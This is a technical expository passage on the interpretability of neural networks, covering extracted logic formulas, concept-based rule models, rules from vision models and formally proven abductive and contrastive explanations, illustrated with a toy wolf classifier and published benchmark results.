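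In Ciravegna and colleagues' example, a network has learned "exclusive or". It outputs 1 for the inputs (0.2, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.3), which round to (0, 1) and (1, 0). This gives the correct formula, "(not c1 and c2) or (c1 and not c2)". The simplification step removes conditions that make no difference, for example by reducing "(person and nose) or (not person and nose)" to "nose".

Unlike a full truth table, the table in step 3 lists only the combinations that occurred in the data, so *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) calls it an "empirical truth table". Some rows may appear many times. To keep the formula short, the paper's program ranks the "and"s by the number of cases they cover and adds them in that order for as long as the formula's accuracy on separate validation data improves. This stops outliers from cluttering the formula,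 but it can also leave out rare cases that did occur in the data.

There are several ways to discard concepts in step 2. The strictest limits every neuron to between two and nine incoming connections, so that each neuron has a short formula. Ciravegna and colleagues found that this strongly reduced accuracy. A milder method removes only whole concepts. It drops any concept whose outgoing weights have a total size less than half the largest total for any concept.

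### The entropy layer

Barbiero and colleagues built the choice of concepts into training. For each class, the first layer of their network measures the relevance of concept j by adding up the sizes of the weights that connect it to the layer's units:

γⱼ = Σₕ |wⱼₕ|

A function called softmax then converts these totals into shares that add up to 1:

αⱼ = exp(γⱼ/τ) / Σₗ exp(γₗ/τ)

The number τ, called the temperature, controls how strongly the concepts compete. At a low temperature, the most relevant concept gets almost the whole share, and at a high temperature, all concepts get about the same. The layer multiplies each concept score by αⱼ / max α, so the most relevant concept keeps its full score and the others shrink. Training minimises

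task loss + λ Σ H(α), where H(α) = −Σⱼ αⱼ log αⱼ

and the first sum runs over the classes. H is the entropy of the shares. It is 0 when one concept has the whole share and highest when all the shares are equal, so a larger λ pushes the network towards fewer concepts. After training, the program keeps a concept in the truth table only if its multiplier is at least 0.5.

A concept below this cut-off disappears from the formula, but the network still receives it. Suppose the layer has a single unit with the toy wolf classifier's weights of 2, 1 and 1 for snow, trees and pointed ears, and τ is 1. The shares are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, and their entropy is 0.98, out of a maximum of 1.10 for three concepts. The multipliers are 1, 0.37 and 0.37, so the unit computes 2c1 + 0.37c2 + 0.37c3. If the threshold is still 2 and every score is 0 or 1, the unit outputs "wolf" in the same three cases as before,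 because snow alone gives exactly 2 and adding trees or ears takes the sum above it. But trees and ears are both below the cut-off, so the truth table has a column only for snow. The extracted formula is "snow", which omits that trees or ears are also required for the output "wolf".

### Fidelity and consistency on four tasks

Barbiero and colleagues tested the entropy layer on four tasks: predicting from hospital records whether intensive-care patients would recover or die (MIMIC-II), predicting from political data whether a country was an electoral democracy (V-Dem), classifying images of handwritten digits as odd or even (MNIST), and classifying images of birds into 200 species (CUB).

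| Task | Accuracy of the network | Fidelity of the formulas | Consistency of the formulas | Consistency of decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | 79.1% | 79.1% | 28.8% | 40.5% |
| V-Dem | 94.5% | 90.9% | 46.3% | 72.0% |
| MNIST | 99.8% | 99.6% | 100% | 41.7% |
| CUB | 93.0% | 99.9% | 35.5% | 21.5% |

These were good results for 2021. The networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones, and they beat decision trees by 9 percentage points on V-Dem and 11 on CUB. An earlier kind of logic network, which used the strict limit on connections, had fidelity between 52% and 77% on the same tasks.

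Ciravegna and colleagues wrote that with a network designed for interpretation, "the extracted explanations will perfectly match the classifier predictions". On the hospital dataset, MIMIC-II, the formula and the network disagreed about roughly one patient in five. For those patients, a doctor who used the formula to understand the network's prediction would be reading the reasons for a different prediction. Barbiero and colleagues mention MIMIC-II as the only task where fidelity was not above 90%, but it is also the task where a wrong explanation could do the most harm.

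The figure for birds is less impressive than it looks if it comes from comparing the formula and the network one species at a time. With 200 equally common species, a formula that is never true would agree with an accurate network on about 99.5% of photographs. A better test would be how often a species' formula is true when the network picks that species.

Consistency measures how often the same concepts appear in the formulas when the researchers retrain the network five times on different parts of the data. It was low on MIMIC-II and CUB. One possible reason is that the five networks rely on different concepts, in which case each formula could be faithful to its own network. Another is that many formulas fit the same cases, and small changes in the data determine which one the program finds. The consistency figures alone can't distinguish the two. Either way, a formula from one training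 run is poor evidence about the task itself, such as which symptoms predict death. Decision trees were also inconsistent on these two datasets, so the problem isn't specific to neural networks.

### The cases behind "for all"

The data may cover only a small part of a formula's truth table, as the formula for odd digits shows. Barbiero and colleagues point out that only their method found the logically correct formula, which joins "one", "three", "five", "seven" and "nine" with "exclusive or". Ten digit concepts have 1,024 combinations of true and false, but an image of a single digit should make just one concept true, which leaves ten combinations. On those ten, a plain "or" of the five odd digits gives the same results. The data therefore can't determine which formula describes what the network would do if its scores for "one" and "three" were both high.

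The toy classifier has the same problem with only three concepts. Suppose no photograph in the data shows snow and pointed ears without trees. The empirical truth table then has seven rows. The output is "wolf" in two of them, the row with snow and trees but no ears and the row with all three concepts. The extracted formula simplifies to "snow and trees", and its fidelity is 100% on the training data and on any test set with the same gap. But a photograph of an Arctic wolf on open tundra has scores of (1, 0, 1). The classifier's sum is 3, so it outputs "wolf", but the formula gives "not wolf".

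Errors on combinations missing from a large dataset can mislead people who use an explanation to work out what would happen if something were different. From "snow and trees", a developer would conclude that removing the trees from a picture always changes the output, but it doesn't when the picture contains pointed ears. The errors hardly matter for predicting the network's outputs on similar data, where the missing combinations are probably rare or impossible.

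If a formula involves only a few concepts, an engineer can fill in the missing rows by running the head on every combination of 0s and 1s. The formula can still disagree with the classifier when scores fall between 0 and 1. For example, at scores of (0.6, 0.6, 0.1), the toy classifier's sum is 1.9 and the output is "not wolf". Rounding the scores gives (1, 1, 0), for which even the correct formula, "snow and (trees or ears)", gives "wolf". If the three scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula and the classifier would disagree on one sixth of all inputs.

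Despite these gaps, both papers present their formulas with "for all" in front. Barbiero and colleagues write one version for all concept combinations and another for all inputs to the encoder, such as every possible image. Ciravegna and colleagues acknowledge that training can match the formula to the network only on the sampled cases, and that they assume the match generalises to the rest of the concept space. The "for all" is therefore a hypothesis, and the tests support a weaker statement. If a formula and a network agree on all of 1,000 randomly chosen cases, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 0.3% of cases from the same source. This bound does not apply to cases from elsewhere, such as a new hospital.

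*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) studies networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network. It combines explanations that are guaranteed for individual nodes into rules for the whole network. The combined rules have no explicit guarantee of this kind, and the paper treats their high fidelity as empirical evidence. The rules agreed with the network 90.7% of the time on the Cora dataset and 99.9% on PubMed, compared with 78.6% and 69.7% for an earlier method that used about four to five times as many rules.

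Gaps in the data also affect what a network learns. *COCOLogic-V2* (2026) tested concept-based models on photographs labelled by known logical rules, including near misses, which are images that almost satisfy a rule. The models mostly learned to separate the positive images from the easy negatives rather than learning the rules. If a training set has few near misses, a formula can be faithful to the network and still give the wrong rule for the task.

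### Models that run the formula

A more radical way to address the fidelity problem is to make the formula part of the model. The formula then always matches the decision, because the computer produces the decision by evaluating the formula.

The Deep Concept Reasoner, which Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues presented in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (2023), does this with a new rule for every input. It represents each concept twice, as a truth value between 0 and 1 and as a vector of numbers with no fixed meaning. From the vectors, two small networks construct the rule. One decides whether each concept is relevant to the class, and the other decides whether the concept should appear as it is or with a "not". The model then evaluates the rule on the truth values alone:

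class score = minᵢ max(1 − rᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the relevance of concept i, and ℓᵢ is its truth value, or 1 minus that value if the rule negates the concept. An irrelevant concept contributes 1, which never lowers the minimum. In the paper's example, an object is soft, yellow and not round, and the networks construct the rule "not round and yellow" for "banana". "Soft" is irrelevant, so it contributes 1. The other two conditions are also 1, so the score is 1. If the truth value of "yellow" were 0.7, the score would be 0.7, without rounding.

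The rule produces the output but may not contain the reason for it, because the vectors allow leakage. Suppose "snow" is the only concept and its vector also reveals which animal is in the photograph. The model could construct the rule "snow" for wolves on snow and "not snow" for wolves elsewhere, and both rules would be true. For huskies it could construct "not snow" on snow and "snow" elsewhere, and both would be false. Every decision would be correct and every explanation would be about snow, although snow doesn't help to tell the animals apart.

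The results suggest that the Deep Concept Reasoner does depend on this extra information. It outperformed other interpretable models by up to 25% on a standard measure of classification, with the largest gains on tasks where the vectors hold more information than the truth values. In a test on celebrity photographs, the researchers trained the models with one set of concepts and tested them with a partly different set. The other interpretable models did little better than chance, but the Deep Concept Reasoner still worked, which Barbiero and colleagues attribute to the vectors.

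Rules for single inputs don't combine into a reliable global formula either. Barbiero and colleagues join the rules from the training data with "or" to summarise each class. On artificial tasks with known rules, the rounded rules matched the originals with error rates of 0.02% or less. But Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that the global rules may not match the model's exact reasoning. In the snow example, the wolves' rules would combine into "snow or not snow", which is also true of every husky.

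*Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that learns a rulebook, which is fixed before anyone uses the model. Each rule is an "and" that requires some concepts to be true and others to be false, and ignores the rest. For each input, a neural network selects one rule, and the model evaluates it on the concept scores. An engineer can read the whole rulebook in advance and prove statements that hold whichever rule the network selects. In one test, the researchers proved that the model would never label a face "wavy hair" if the concept "bald" was true, because every rule for wavy hair that could come out true contained "not bald".

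These proofs show what a decision requires, but generally not what is enough for it. Suppose the rulebook for "wolf" contains "snow and trees" and "snow and ears". Then the model never outputs "wolf" without snow. But snow and trees don't guarantee "wolf", because for a photograph with snow and trees but no pointed ears, the network might select "snow and ears", which is false for that photograph. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) extends the design to rules that define concepts in terms of other concepts. It accepts that applying all the rules directly may give wrong predictions, since only the selected rule has to be right.

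In the extreme case, the choice of rule alone determines the answer. Debot and colleagues prove that their model can reproduce any yes-or-no classifier with three trivial rules: one that is always true, one that requires every concept to be true and one that requires every concept to be false. At least one of the last two is always false, so the selecting network can produce either answer for any input, which they note would make it a mere proxy for the output. To discourage this, they add a term to the training objective that favours rules resembling the concepts in the images those rules apply to.

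This makes the rules more sensible, but the choice of rule still carries information that the concepts lack. In one experiment, models had to add two handwritten digits after the researchers removed the concepts for the digits 0 and 1. A bottleneck model with a small neural network as its head reached 72.5% accuracy, and the rulebook model reached 94.7%. Both used concept scores rounded to 0 or 1, so the missing information can only have come through the choice of rule. The explanation shows which rule the network selected but not why it selected that rule.

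A third design gets rid of the neural network that constructs or selects rules. In a Łukasiewicz neural network, named after a logic whose truth values range from 0 to 1, the neurons themselves are the logical connectives:

x and y = max(0, x + y − 1)

x or y = min(1, x + y)

not x = 1 − x

A neuron can compute these operations exactly if it adds its inputs with weights of 1 or −1, adds a whole-number bias, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. With two positive weights, a bias of −1 gives "and" and a bias of 0 gives "or". Two such neurons are enough for "snow and (trees or ears)". If the scores are 0.6 for snow, 0.6 for trees and 0.1 for ears, the "or" gives 0.7 and the "and" gives 0.3. The formula and the network agree because they are the same calculation. This holds for every score between 0 and 1, so the "for all" in front of the formula is justified over that range.

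Getting a trained network into this form is difficult. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, compared three ways of pushing the weights to whole numbers on six small datasets. One succeeded in every run. Another found the formula "not (body shape or jacket colour)", which classified 97.2% of cases correctly on an artificial benchmark. But whole-number weights don't always make a neuron readable. A neuron with three positive weights and a bias of −1 outputs 1 when at least two of its inputs are 1, which is neither a plain "and" nor a plain "or". Leandro's program tries to split such a neuron into simpler ones. If it can't, it uses the closest match, so the formula is again an approximation. Leandro also proves that in deeper networks with connections that skip layers, the neurons where two paths merge always compute "and" or "or". The layers in between have no such guarantee,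 so a formula extracted from such a network may contain unreadable parts and explain the network only partly.

Of the four meanings of "faithful", running the formula ensures fidelity and also mechanism match for the last step, because the model does evaluate that formula. How much can be proved from the formula depends on the design. In a fully converted Łukasiewicz network, the formula determines the output for all concept scores, whereas a rulebook gives mainly necessary conditions, and a Deep Concept Reasoner's rule applies to one input. None of these designs ensures grounding, so pedestrians could still activate a "red light" score.

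These benefits also disappear if the designers let the decision bypass the formula. *CLMN* (2025) adds a rule layer to language models, but states that a classifier using only the rules would perform badly because it wouldn't make full use of the model's other features. *LogicCBMs* (2025) is stricter and predicts the class through logic operations on the concepts. It reports that this improved accuracy and the response to corrections.

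### Rules from deep vision models

Most image networks in use have no named concepts and are unlikely to be rebuilt around a formula. In 2025, two overlapping groups of researchers returned to extracting rules from trained networks, including some trained on ImageNet. Both groups made the problem manageable by covering only the last layer.

Geng, Xu and colleagues' method, NeuroLogic, selects the 15 activations that contribute most to each class and sets a threshold for each one. It chooses the threshold that maximises

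share of the class's images at or above the threshold + share of other images below it

Each activation then becomes a predicate, a condition that is true when the activation is at or above its threshold and false otherwise. The method records which combinations of predicates occur in images of the class and joins them with "or". For ResNet-50, the rules contained an average of 236 "and"s per class. They classified 71.3% of images correctly, compared with 76.1% for the network. For a smaller network on handwritten digits, the rules contained over 1,600 "and"s per digit and classified 89.4% of new images correctly, compared with 97.6% for the network.

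Rules can keep most of a network's accuracy without having high fidelity. If ResNet-50 is wrong on 23.9% of images and the rules on 28.7%, they could agree on 95% of images if they make mostly the same mistakes, but on only 47% if their mistakes are entirely different. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), which extracts logic programs from small networks, also treats similar accuracy as a sign of high fidelity. The inference is safer there, because the best network was 96.3% accurate and its program 94%, so they must agree on at least 90.3% of cases.

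Geng, Ye and colleagues (2025) published agreement figures for the second method, VisionLogic, in *Learning Interpretable Logic Rules from Deep Vision Models*. They tested it on four networks, with images that hadn't been used to find the rules.

| Network | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of VisionLogic | Agreement between them | Predicates per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.9% | 57.8% | 62.2% | 567 |
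| ConvNet-Base | 83.8% | 67.3% | 72.1% | 825 |
| ViT-B | 81.1% | 65.0% | 70.5% | 1,077 |
| Swin-T | 81.5% | 64.6% | 69.7% | 1,227 |

VisionLogic and the network chose different classes for roughly 30% to 40% of images. The researchers also report a corrected accuracy of 80.3% for ConvNet-Base, which counts only the 83.8% of images whose true class was among those VisionLogic could consider. This is almost as high as the network's accuracy, but selecting those images requires already knowing their true classes.

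The figures also don't measure the formulas themselves. Geng, Ye and colleagues found that exact formulas generalised poorly to new images, so VisionLogic classifies with a score instead. It ranks the predicates of each class by how often they are true, then picks the class whose predicates that are true in the image have the best average rank. In the paper's small example, the formula for a class is "(p2 and p3) or (p1 and p2) or (p1 and p3)", and p1 is the most common predicate. If only p1 is true in an image, the formula is false, but the average rank is 1, the best possible, so VisionLogic could still choose the class. A user would therefore be mistaken to read the formula as the reason for VisionLogic's choice, and whether it captures the network's own reasons is a separate question.

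The predicates start out as numbered activations, and people have to name them. In NeuroLogic, a program finds the part of the image where the activation is strongest, masks it and checks whether the predicate becomes false. A person then looks at such regions from many images and decides what they have in common. VisionLogic looks for the smallest box that switches the predicate off when filled with random noise, then checks that this box alone, surrounded by noise, switches it on again. Human annotators then outline and name the concept. These tests give better evidence than noticing that a neuron is often active when a beak is visible, because they show that the region affects the predicate. But they don't show which property of the region is responsible.

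The names given to predicates are uncertain even in the papers' own examples. NeuroLogic produced the rule "tires and truck body and truck head" for garbage trucks, which held for 779 of 904 images. Geng, Xu and colleagues describe predicate 1196 in one place as responding to the truck's surroundings, such as the road and nearby buildings, and in another as responding to the truck's body. This may be a slip, but the difference matters because a network that recognises trucks by their surroundings has the same flaw as one that recognises wolves by snow.

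In VisionLogic, one predicate responds to both foxes' ears and church tops, perhaps because both are triangular. Another responds to a squirrel's tail in some images and also to its paws. When the researchers moved the tail elsewhere in the picture, the predicate became false. If that predicate were named "squirrel's tail", a formula using it would treat the tail as absent even though it is visible.

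## Proven sufficient reasons for a decision

A formula extracted from a network's behaviour can match every tested case and fail on the next one. A proof rules this out for the inputs it covers because it is based on the network's weights, not a sample of its outputs. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022), in *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, illustrate the difference with an invented story in which a bank approves one friend's loan application and rejects another's, but gives both the same explanation: an age between 30 and 45 and an income between 50,000 and 70,000. The paper cites tests in which this happened with popular explanation methods up to 99.7% of the time, depending on the dataset and the model. If the conditions provably guaranteed approval, no rejected applicant could meet them.

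### What is enough, and what would have to change

A set S of features is a weak abductive explanation for an input v if it is proven that every input in a domain D that matches v on S produces the same output, π(v). The set of all features always meets this condition, so sufficiency alone is not very informative. An abductive explanation is a weak one with no redundant features. It need not be the smallest, since a completely different set might be sufficient with fewer features.

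Contrastive explanations answer the opposite question, which is what would have to change for the output to be different. A set S is a weak contrastive explanation if

there is an x in D that agrees with v on every feature outside S and has π(x) ≠ π(v).

A set of features S is a contrastive explanation if changing only the features in S can change the model's decision, and no smaller subset of S is enough. Marques-Silva (2024) points out in *Logic-Based Explainability* that an input altered this way to change the decision is an adversarial example. Software that searches for adversarial examples can therefore also help to find explanations.

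For the toy wolf classifier, let D be the eight rows of its truth table. A photograph with snow, trees and pointed ears, (1,1,1), has two abductive explanations, {snow, trees} and {snow, ears}. It also has two contrastive explanations. One is {snow}, because removing the snow is enough to change the output. The other is {trees, ears}, because removing both changes the output but removing either alone does not.

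A feature is relevant if it occurs in at least one abductive explanation, and necessary if it occurs in all of them. Here all three features are relevant, but only snow is necessary. Joining the two abductive explanations with "or" gives the logic "snow and (trees or ears)", which the SHAP scores for this photograph couldn't show.

The two kinds of explanation determine each other. Every abductive explanation must share a feature with every contrastive one. Otherwise, we could hold the abductive explanation's features fixed and still change the output by altering the contrastive set, so the abductive explanation wouldn't guarantee the output. A set that shares a member with every set in a collection is called a hitting set. To hit both {snow} and {trees, ears}, we need snow and either trees or ears, which gives the two abductive explanations. To hit both {snow, trees} and {snow, ears}, we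 need either snow alone or trees and ears together, which gives the two contrastive ones.

### Freeing one feature at a time

The standard way to find an abductive explanation is the deletion algorithm. It starts with every feature held at its value in v, then goes through the features in some order. It frees each feature in turn, letting it take any value in the domain, and uses a verifier to check whether the output can now change. If the output can change, the algorithm holds the feature at its value in v again. If not, the feature stays free for the rest of the run.

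On the toy photograph, with the order trees, ears, snow, the run looks like this.

| Feature to test | Features still held | Can the output change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | Snow, ears | No | Trees stay free |
| Ears | Snow | Yes, at (1,0,0) | Hold ears |
| Snow | Ears | Yes, at (0,0,1) | Hold snow |

The answer is {snow, ears}. If we test the ears before the trees, we get {snow, trees} instead. Both are correct, but the user sees only one and may not know that it depends on the order of testing. Someone who reads "snow and pointed ears" could easily conclude that the trees played no part.

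One pass is enough because holding more features fixed can never weaken the guarantee. If the output could change when the algorithm freed the ears, it could still change with more features free. But the algorithm can't test each feature separately and then free all the harmless ones together, because the trees and the ears would each pass alone and it would free both.

The deletion algorithm makes one call to the verifier per feature, or 784 calls for a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels. *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification* (Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues) describes a binary search that tests blocks of features instead. The number of calls grows with k log m, where m is the number of features and k is the size of the largest abductive explanation. The binary search therefore saves many calls only if the explanations are short.

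Programs usually try to free the least important features first, which tends to leave a shorter explanation. *FAME* points out that this is circular, because a user who already knew which features were important would have less need for an explanation.

### Turning a network into constraints

For the toy classifier, a person can answer the verifier's question by reading a table. For a network with continuous inputs, a program translates the weights into equations and inequalities and passes them to a solver. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev show how to do this for a network with one ReLU unit. We can write the toy classifier in the same way. Let t = max(2c1 + c2 + c3 − 2, 0), with "wolf" as the output when t is greater than 0. The constraints are

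2c1 + c2 + c3 − 2 = t − s, with t ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0

if z = 1 then t = 0, and if z = 0 then s = 0, where z is either 0 or 1.

The variable s takes up the negative part that the ReLU removes, and z records whether the unit is off.

To test {snow, trees}, the program adds c1 = 1, c2 = 1 and t = 0, and searches for a solution, which would be a photograph with snow and trees that the classifier doesn't label "wolf". The first equation becomes 1 + c3 = −s. The left side is at least 1 and the right side is at most 0, so no solution exists, which proves that snow and trees are sufficient for the label "wolf". If the program fixes snow but not trees, c2 = 0, c3 = 0 and s = 0 give a solution, which is a counterexample showing that snow alone isn't sufficient.

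Every ReLU unit adds an on-or-off variable, so a network with 50 units has up to 2⁵⁰ combinations. Solvers can rule out most of them without checking each one, but the time needed still rises steeply as the network grows. In *Slice and Explain*, Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) trained networks with 16 neurons per layer on a dataset with 14 features. Explaining a set of cases took 32 seconds with two hidden layers, 150 seconds with three and 6,156 seconds with four.

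Queiroz and colleagues then tried splitting the range of up to three features in half and checking each part separately, since some ReLU units are always on or always off within a smaller range. For the network with four hidden layers, this reduced the time to 3,867 seconds. The largest reduction on any dataset was about 40%, but on a hepatitis dataset the time rose from 463 to 626 seconds. They chose the features to split at random, so a better choice might help.

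### Bounds instead of exact answers

A cheaper method is to calculate a range for every neuron, layer by layer. Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, demonstrate it on a small network with inputs x1 between 0 and 0.7 and x2 between 0.2 and 0.5. It computes

p = max(x1 + x2, 0) and q = max(x1 − x2, 0)

A = p + q and B = p − q

and chooses the class with the higher score, A or B. At x1 = 0.7 and x2 = 0.2, A is 1.4 and B is 0.4, so it chooses A.

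If x2 can vary while x1 stays at 0.7, p lies between 0.9 and 1.2 and q between 0.2 and 0.5. Adding and subtracting the ends of these ranges puts A between 1.1 and 1.7 and B between 0.4 and 1.0. The lowest possible A is above the highest possible B, so x2 can't change the decision, and the program doesn't need the solver. If we let x1 vary instead, the ranges of A and B overlap, so they don't show whether x1 can change the decision.

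These ranges are wider than the true ones. A could reach 1.7 only if p = 1.2, which requires x2 = 0.5, and at the same time q = 0.5, which requires x2 = 0.2. With x1 at 0.7, A is always 1.4. Bound propagation is therefore sound but incomplete. Any feature it frees is safe to free, but it may hold fixed some features that an exact solver would free. The explanation still guarantees the output but may be longer than necessary.

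Gomes and colleagues avoid the extra length by calling an exact solver whenever the bounds fail. They first use the bounds to simplify the solver's constraints. For a network with six layers of 12 neurons that reads handwritten digits, this cut the time to explain 180 images from 3,505 to 376 seconds. On some smaller networks, calculating the bounds took longer than it saved. Their proofs give a strong guarantee because they cover the whole range of every input, but none of their networks had more than 16 neurons in a layer.

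### What no algorithm can promise

Better engineering can speed up explanations for particular networks, but complexity theory limits what any algorithm can guarantee for all of them. Finding the smallest sufficient set of features is NP-hard even for decision trees, meaning that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for many problems that have none known. It is harder still for neural networks. Most programs therefore look for a set from which no feature can be removed without making it insufficient, though that set may not be the smallest.

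A natural way to relax the problem is to accept a high probability instead of a guarantee. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, study sets S that satisfy

Pr(π(x) = π(v), given that x agrees with v on S) ≥ δ

where x is a random input and δ is a threshold that the user chooses. With δ = 0.75 and eight equally likely rows, snow alone is enough to explain the toy photograph. The explanation is shorter, but finding such sets is not easier in general, because holding one more feature can now make things worse. Take a photograph with snow but no trees or ears, which the toy classifier labels "not wolf". With nothing held, five of the eight rows give this output, a probability of 0.625. With snow held, only one row in four does, and the probability falls to 0.25. The deletion algorithm assumes that this can't happen, so it may stop at a set that still contains redundant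 features.

Bassan and colleagues prove that finding a set with no redundant features under this definition is NP-hard for neural networks, even when the random inputs come from a finite dataset. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always find a set whose size is within a bounded factor of the smallest possible, even when the dataset has a single row.

The results are much better for global explanations, which average the same probability over all the inputs v. Holding another feature fixed never lowers this average, so a version of the deletion algorithm works. With a finite dataset, it runs in polynomial time for any model whose output is quick to compute, including large neural networks. If the features are also independent, a fast algorithm finds a global set whose size is within a known factor of the smallest.

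A bank could use a global explanation to learn which columns of its table usually determine the decision across past customers, but a rejected applicant needs to know which ones determined their own. The explanation also depends on the dataset, as with nuSHAP, so it gives no guarantee for inputs outside that dataset.

### FAME and VeriX+

FAME, from March 2026, keeps the strict guarantee for a single input and uses bounds to free many features at once. For each rival class i, it calculates an upper limit on how much that class's score can gain on the predicted class. This gives a budget Bᵢ for the rival and a cost cᵢⱼ, the most that freeing feature j can use up. It is safe to free a whole set A of features together if

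Σⱼ cᵢⱼ ≤ Bᵢ for every rival class i

where the sum runs over the features in A. In the paper's example, the budgets for two rival classes are 10 and 20. Feature 1 costs 2 and 8, feature 2 costs 7 and 4, and feature 3 costs 3 and 3. FAME first frees feature 3, because it uses at most 30% of either budget, while the others use up to 40% and 70%. Adding feature 1 brings the totals to 5 and 11. Feature 2 would raise the first total to 12, so it stays held.

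The costs are too high to be useful if FAME calculates them with every pixel free to vary. It therefore starts by assuming that at most m pixels vary at a time, which gives tighter bounds, and frees no more than m pixels. It then recalculates the bounds and repeats. At the end, it tests the remaining features one by one. FAME doesn't need a preset order for the main search, but which valid explanation the user gets still depends on its rule of picking the feature with the lowest cost.

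The researchers finish with VeriX+, an earlier program that runs an exact verifier, to remove any features they could not free using the loose bounds. They compared this combination with VeriX+ alone on handwritten digits (MNIST) and traffic signs (GTSRB). Each free pixel could change by up to 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for signs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Network | VeriX+ alone: features held | Time | FAME with VeriX+: features held | Time |
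|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 14 s | 224 | 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 57 s | 114 | 34 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 | 56 s | 333 | 9 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 | 185 s | 322 | 138 s |

FAME gave shorter explanations on three of the four networks and was much faster on one where VeriX+ was slow. On the convolutional sign network, its explanations were down to an average of 322 features after about 7 seconds. The exact verifier took most of the remaining time and left that average unchanged, so a user who doesn't need proof of minimality could skip that step. The choice of search also has a large effect on length. On the digits, both methods produce explanations with no redundant pixels, but one averages 160 pixels and the other 114.

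These networks are small. The convolutional one for digits has two convolutional layers with four channels each and is 96% accurate. The researchers also tried a residual network with five convolutional layers, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. VeriX+ consistently ran out of time or memory on this one, so FAME's explanations are, as far as the researchers know, the first formal ones for such a network. One round of freeing released only about 5 of the 1,024 pixels, which shows how loose the bounds become in a deeper network. The repeated search took about 32 minutes per image.

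FAME reports an average of 241 freed pixels for the full procedure but 476 for the repeated search alone, and it doesn't explain the drop. With 241 pixels freed, the explanation still contains 783, about three quarters of the photograph. This is progress for verification, but an explanation that large tells a person very little about why the network chose its answer.

### How the domain changes the answer

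FAME's guarantees cover only small changes to the pixels. For the digits, the proof shows that if we hold 114 pixels fixed, we can change each of the other 670 by up to 0.05 without changing the output. It doesn't show what happens if we blank those 670 pixels out.

The toy classifier shows how much this limit matters. Suppose its three scores can take any value between 0 and 1, and each free score can fall at most a fixed amount below 1.

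| Largest allowed change | Abductive explanations at (1,1,1) |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | The empty set |
| 0.6 | {snow}, {trees} and {ears} |
| 0.9 | {snow} and {trees, ears} |
| 1.0 | {snow, trees} and {snow, ears} |

With a limit of 0.4, the sum 2c1 + c2 + c3 can't fall below 2.4, so the output is "wolf" even when no concept is held fixed. With a limit of 0.6, pointed ears alone are a proven sufficient reason, because the lowest possible sum is 0.8 + 0.4 + 1 = 2.2. But the classifier never outputs "wolf" for a photograph that has only pointed ears. Every row of the table is correct, but a user who sees "pointed ears" without the limit would learn something false about the classifier. The averages for FAME and VeriX+ leave out images like the one in the first row, where no allowed change can alter the output.

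Allowing larger changes means the proof must also cover inputs that could never occur. A solver may hold an applicant's age fixed only because the decision would change for a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev list this as an open problem of formal methods. In the last row of the table, snow alone fails to guarantee the decision only because of photographs in which the scores for trees and ears are both exactly 0.

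One solution is to restrict the domain to realistic inputs. If a developer knows that every snowy photograph contains trees or pointed ears, {snow} becomes a proven sufficient reason even in the last row. Marques-Silva describes work that infers such constraints automatically. The guarantee holds only for inputs that satisfy the constraints. If a program learned them from past photographs, a new photograph can violate them, and {snow} may then no longer be sufficient for the decision.

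The proof also depends on the verifier having no bugs. In other areas of automated reasoning, programs produce certificates that a second program can check, but in 2024 Marques-Silva knew of such work on explanations only for monotonic classifiers, whose output never falls when a feature's value rises.

### More than one valid explanation

Leaving out alternative explanations can be a bigger problem than giving a long one. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev give the example of a rejected loan application, where it is crucial to know whether any explanation includes gender. A bank could truthfully show the applicant an abductive explanation that mentions only income and debts, even though another, equally valid one includes gender. One explanation without gender therefore doesn't show that gender was irrelevant.

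To find out, one can list all the explanations or test directly whether a feature is relevant. The usual way to list them uses the link between the two kinds. A program picks a set of features it hasn't ruled out and checks whether holding them fixed guarantees the output. If so, it shrinks the set to an abductive explanation. If not, the features outside the set are a weak contrastive explanation, which it shrinks to a contrastive explanation. It then excludes every set for which the new explanation already determines the result of this check, and picks another.

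On the toy photograph, this finds four explanations and stops. In general, the number of explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features, and every step needs calls to a verifier. Testing whether one feature is relevant is quick for decision trees, but it is harder than NP-complete problems for some other models, such as classifiers written as formulas in disjunctive normal form. A bank could reasonably find all the explanations for a table with a dozen columns and a small network. Doing so is impractical for a photograph and a network like the one trained on CIFAR-10, where even one explanation took half an hour and wasn't proved minimal.

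### Conditions that people can read

The explanations so far fix each feature at one exact value, such as "snow = 1 and trees = 1", so they are easy to read but very narrow. Kolárik and colleagues compare them with two more general kinds. An interval explanation gives each feature a range. For the toy classifier, "snow at least 0.8 and trees at least 0.5" guarantees "wolf", because 2 × snow + trees is then at least 2.1. A space explanation can be any formula that guarantees the output, such as "2 × snow + trees is greater than 2". This formula covers far more photographs, including all those covered by the interval explanation, but it is harder to understand. The most general space explanation for "wolf" is "2 × snow + trees + ears is greater than 2", which is the classifier itself.

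The probabilistic versions shorten the explanation instead. As Marques-Silva notes, people can keep only a few items in mind at once, and abductive explanations are often much longer than that. Practical algorithms exist for several kinds of model, but the user has to accept some exceptions and trust the assumed distribution of inputs.

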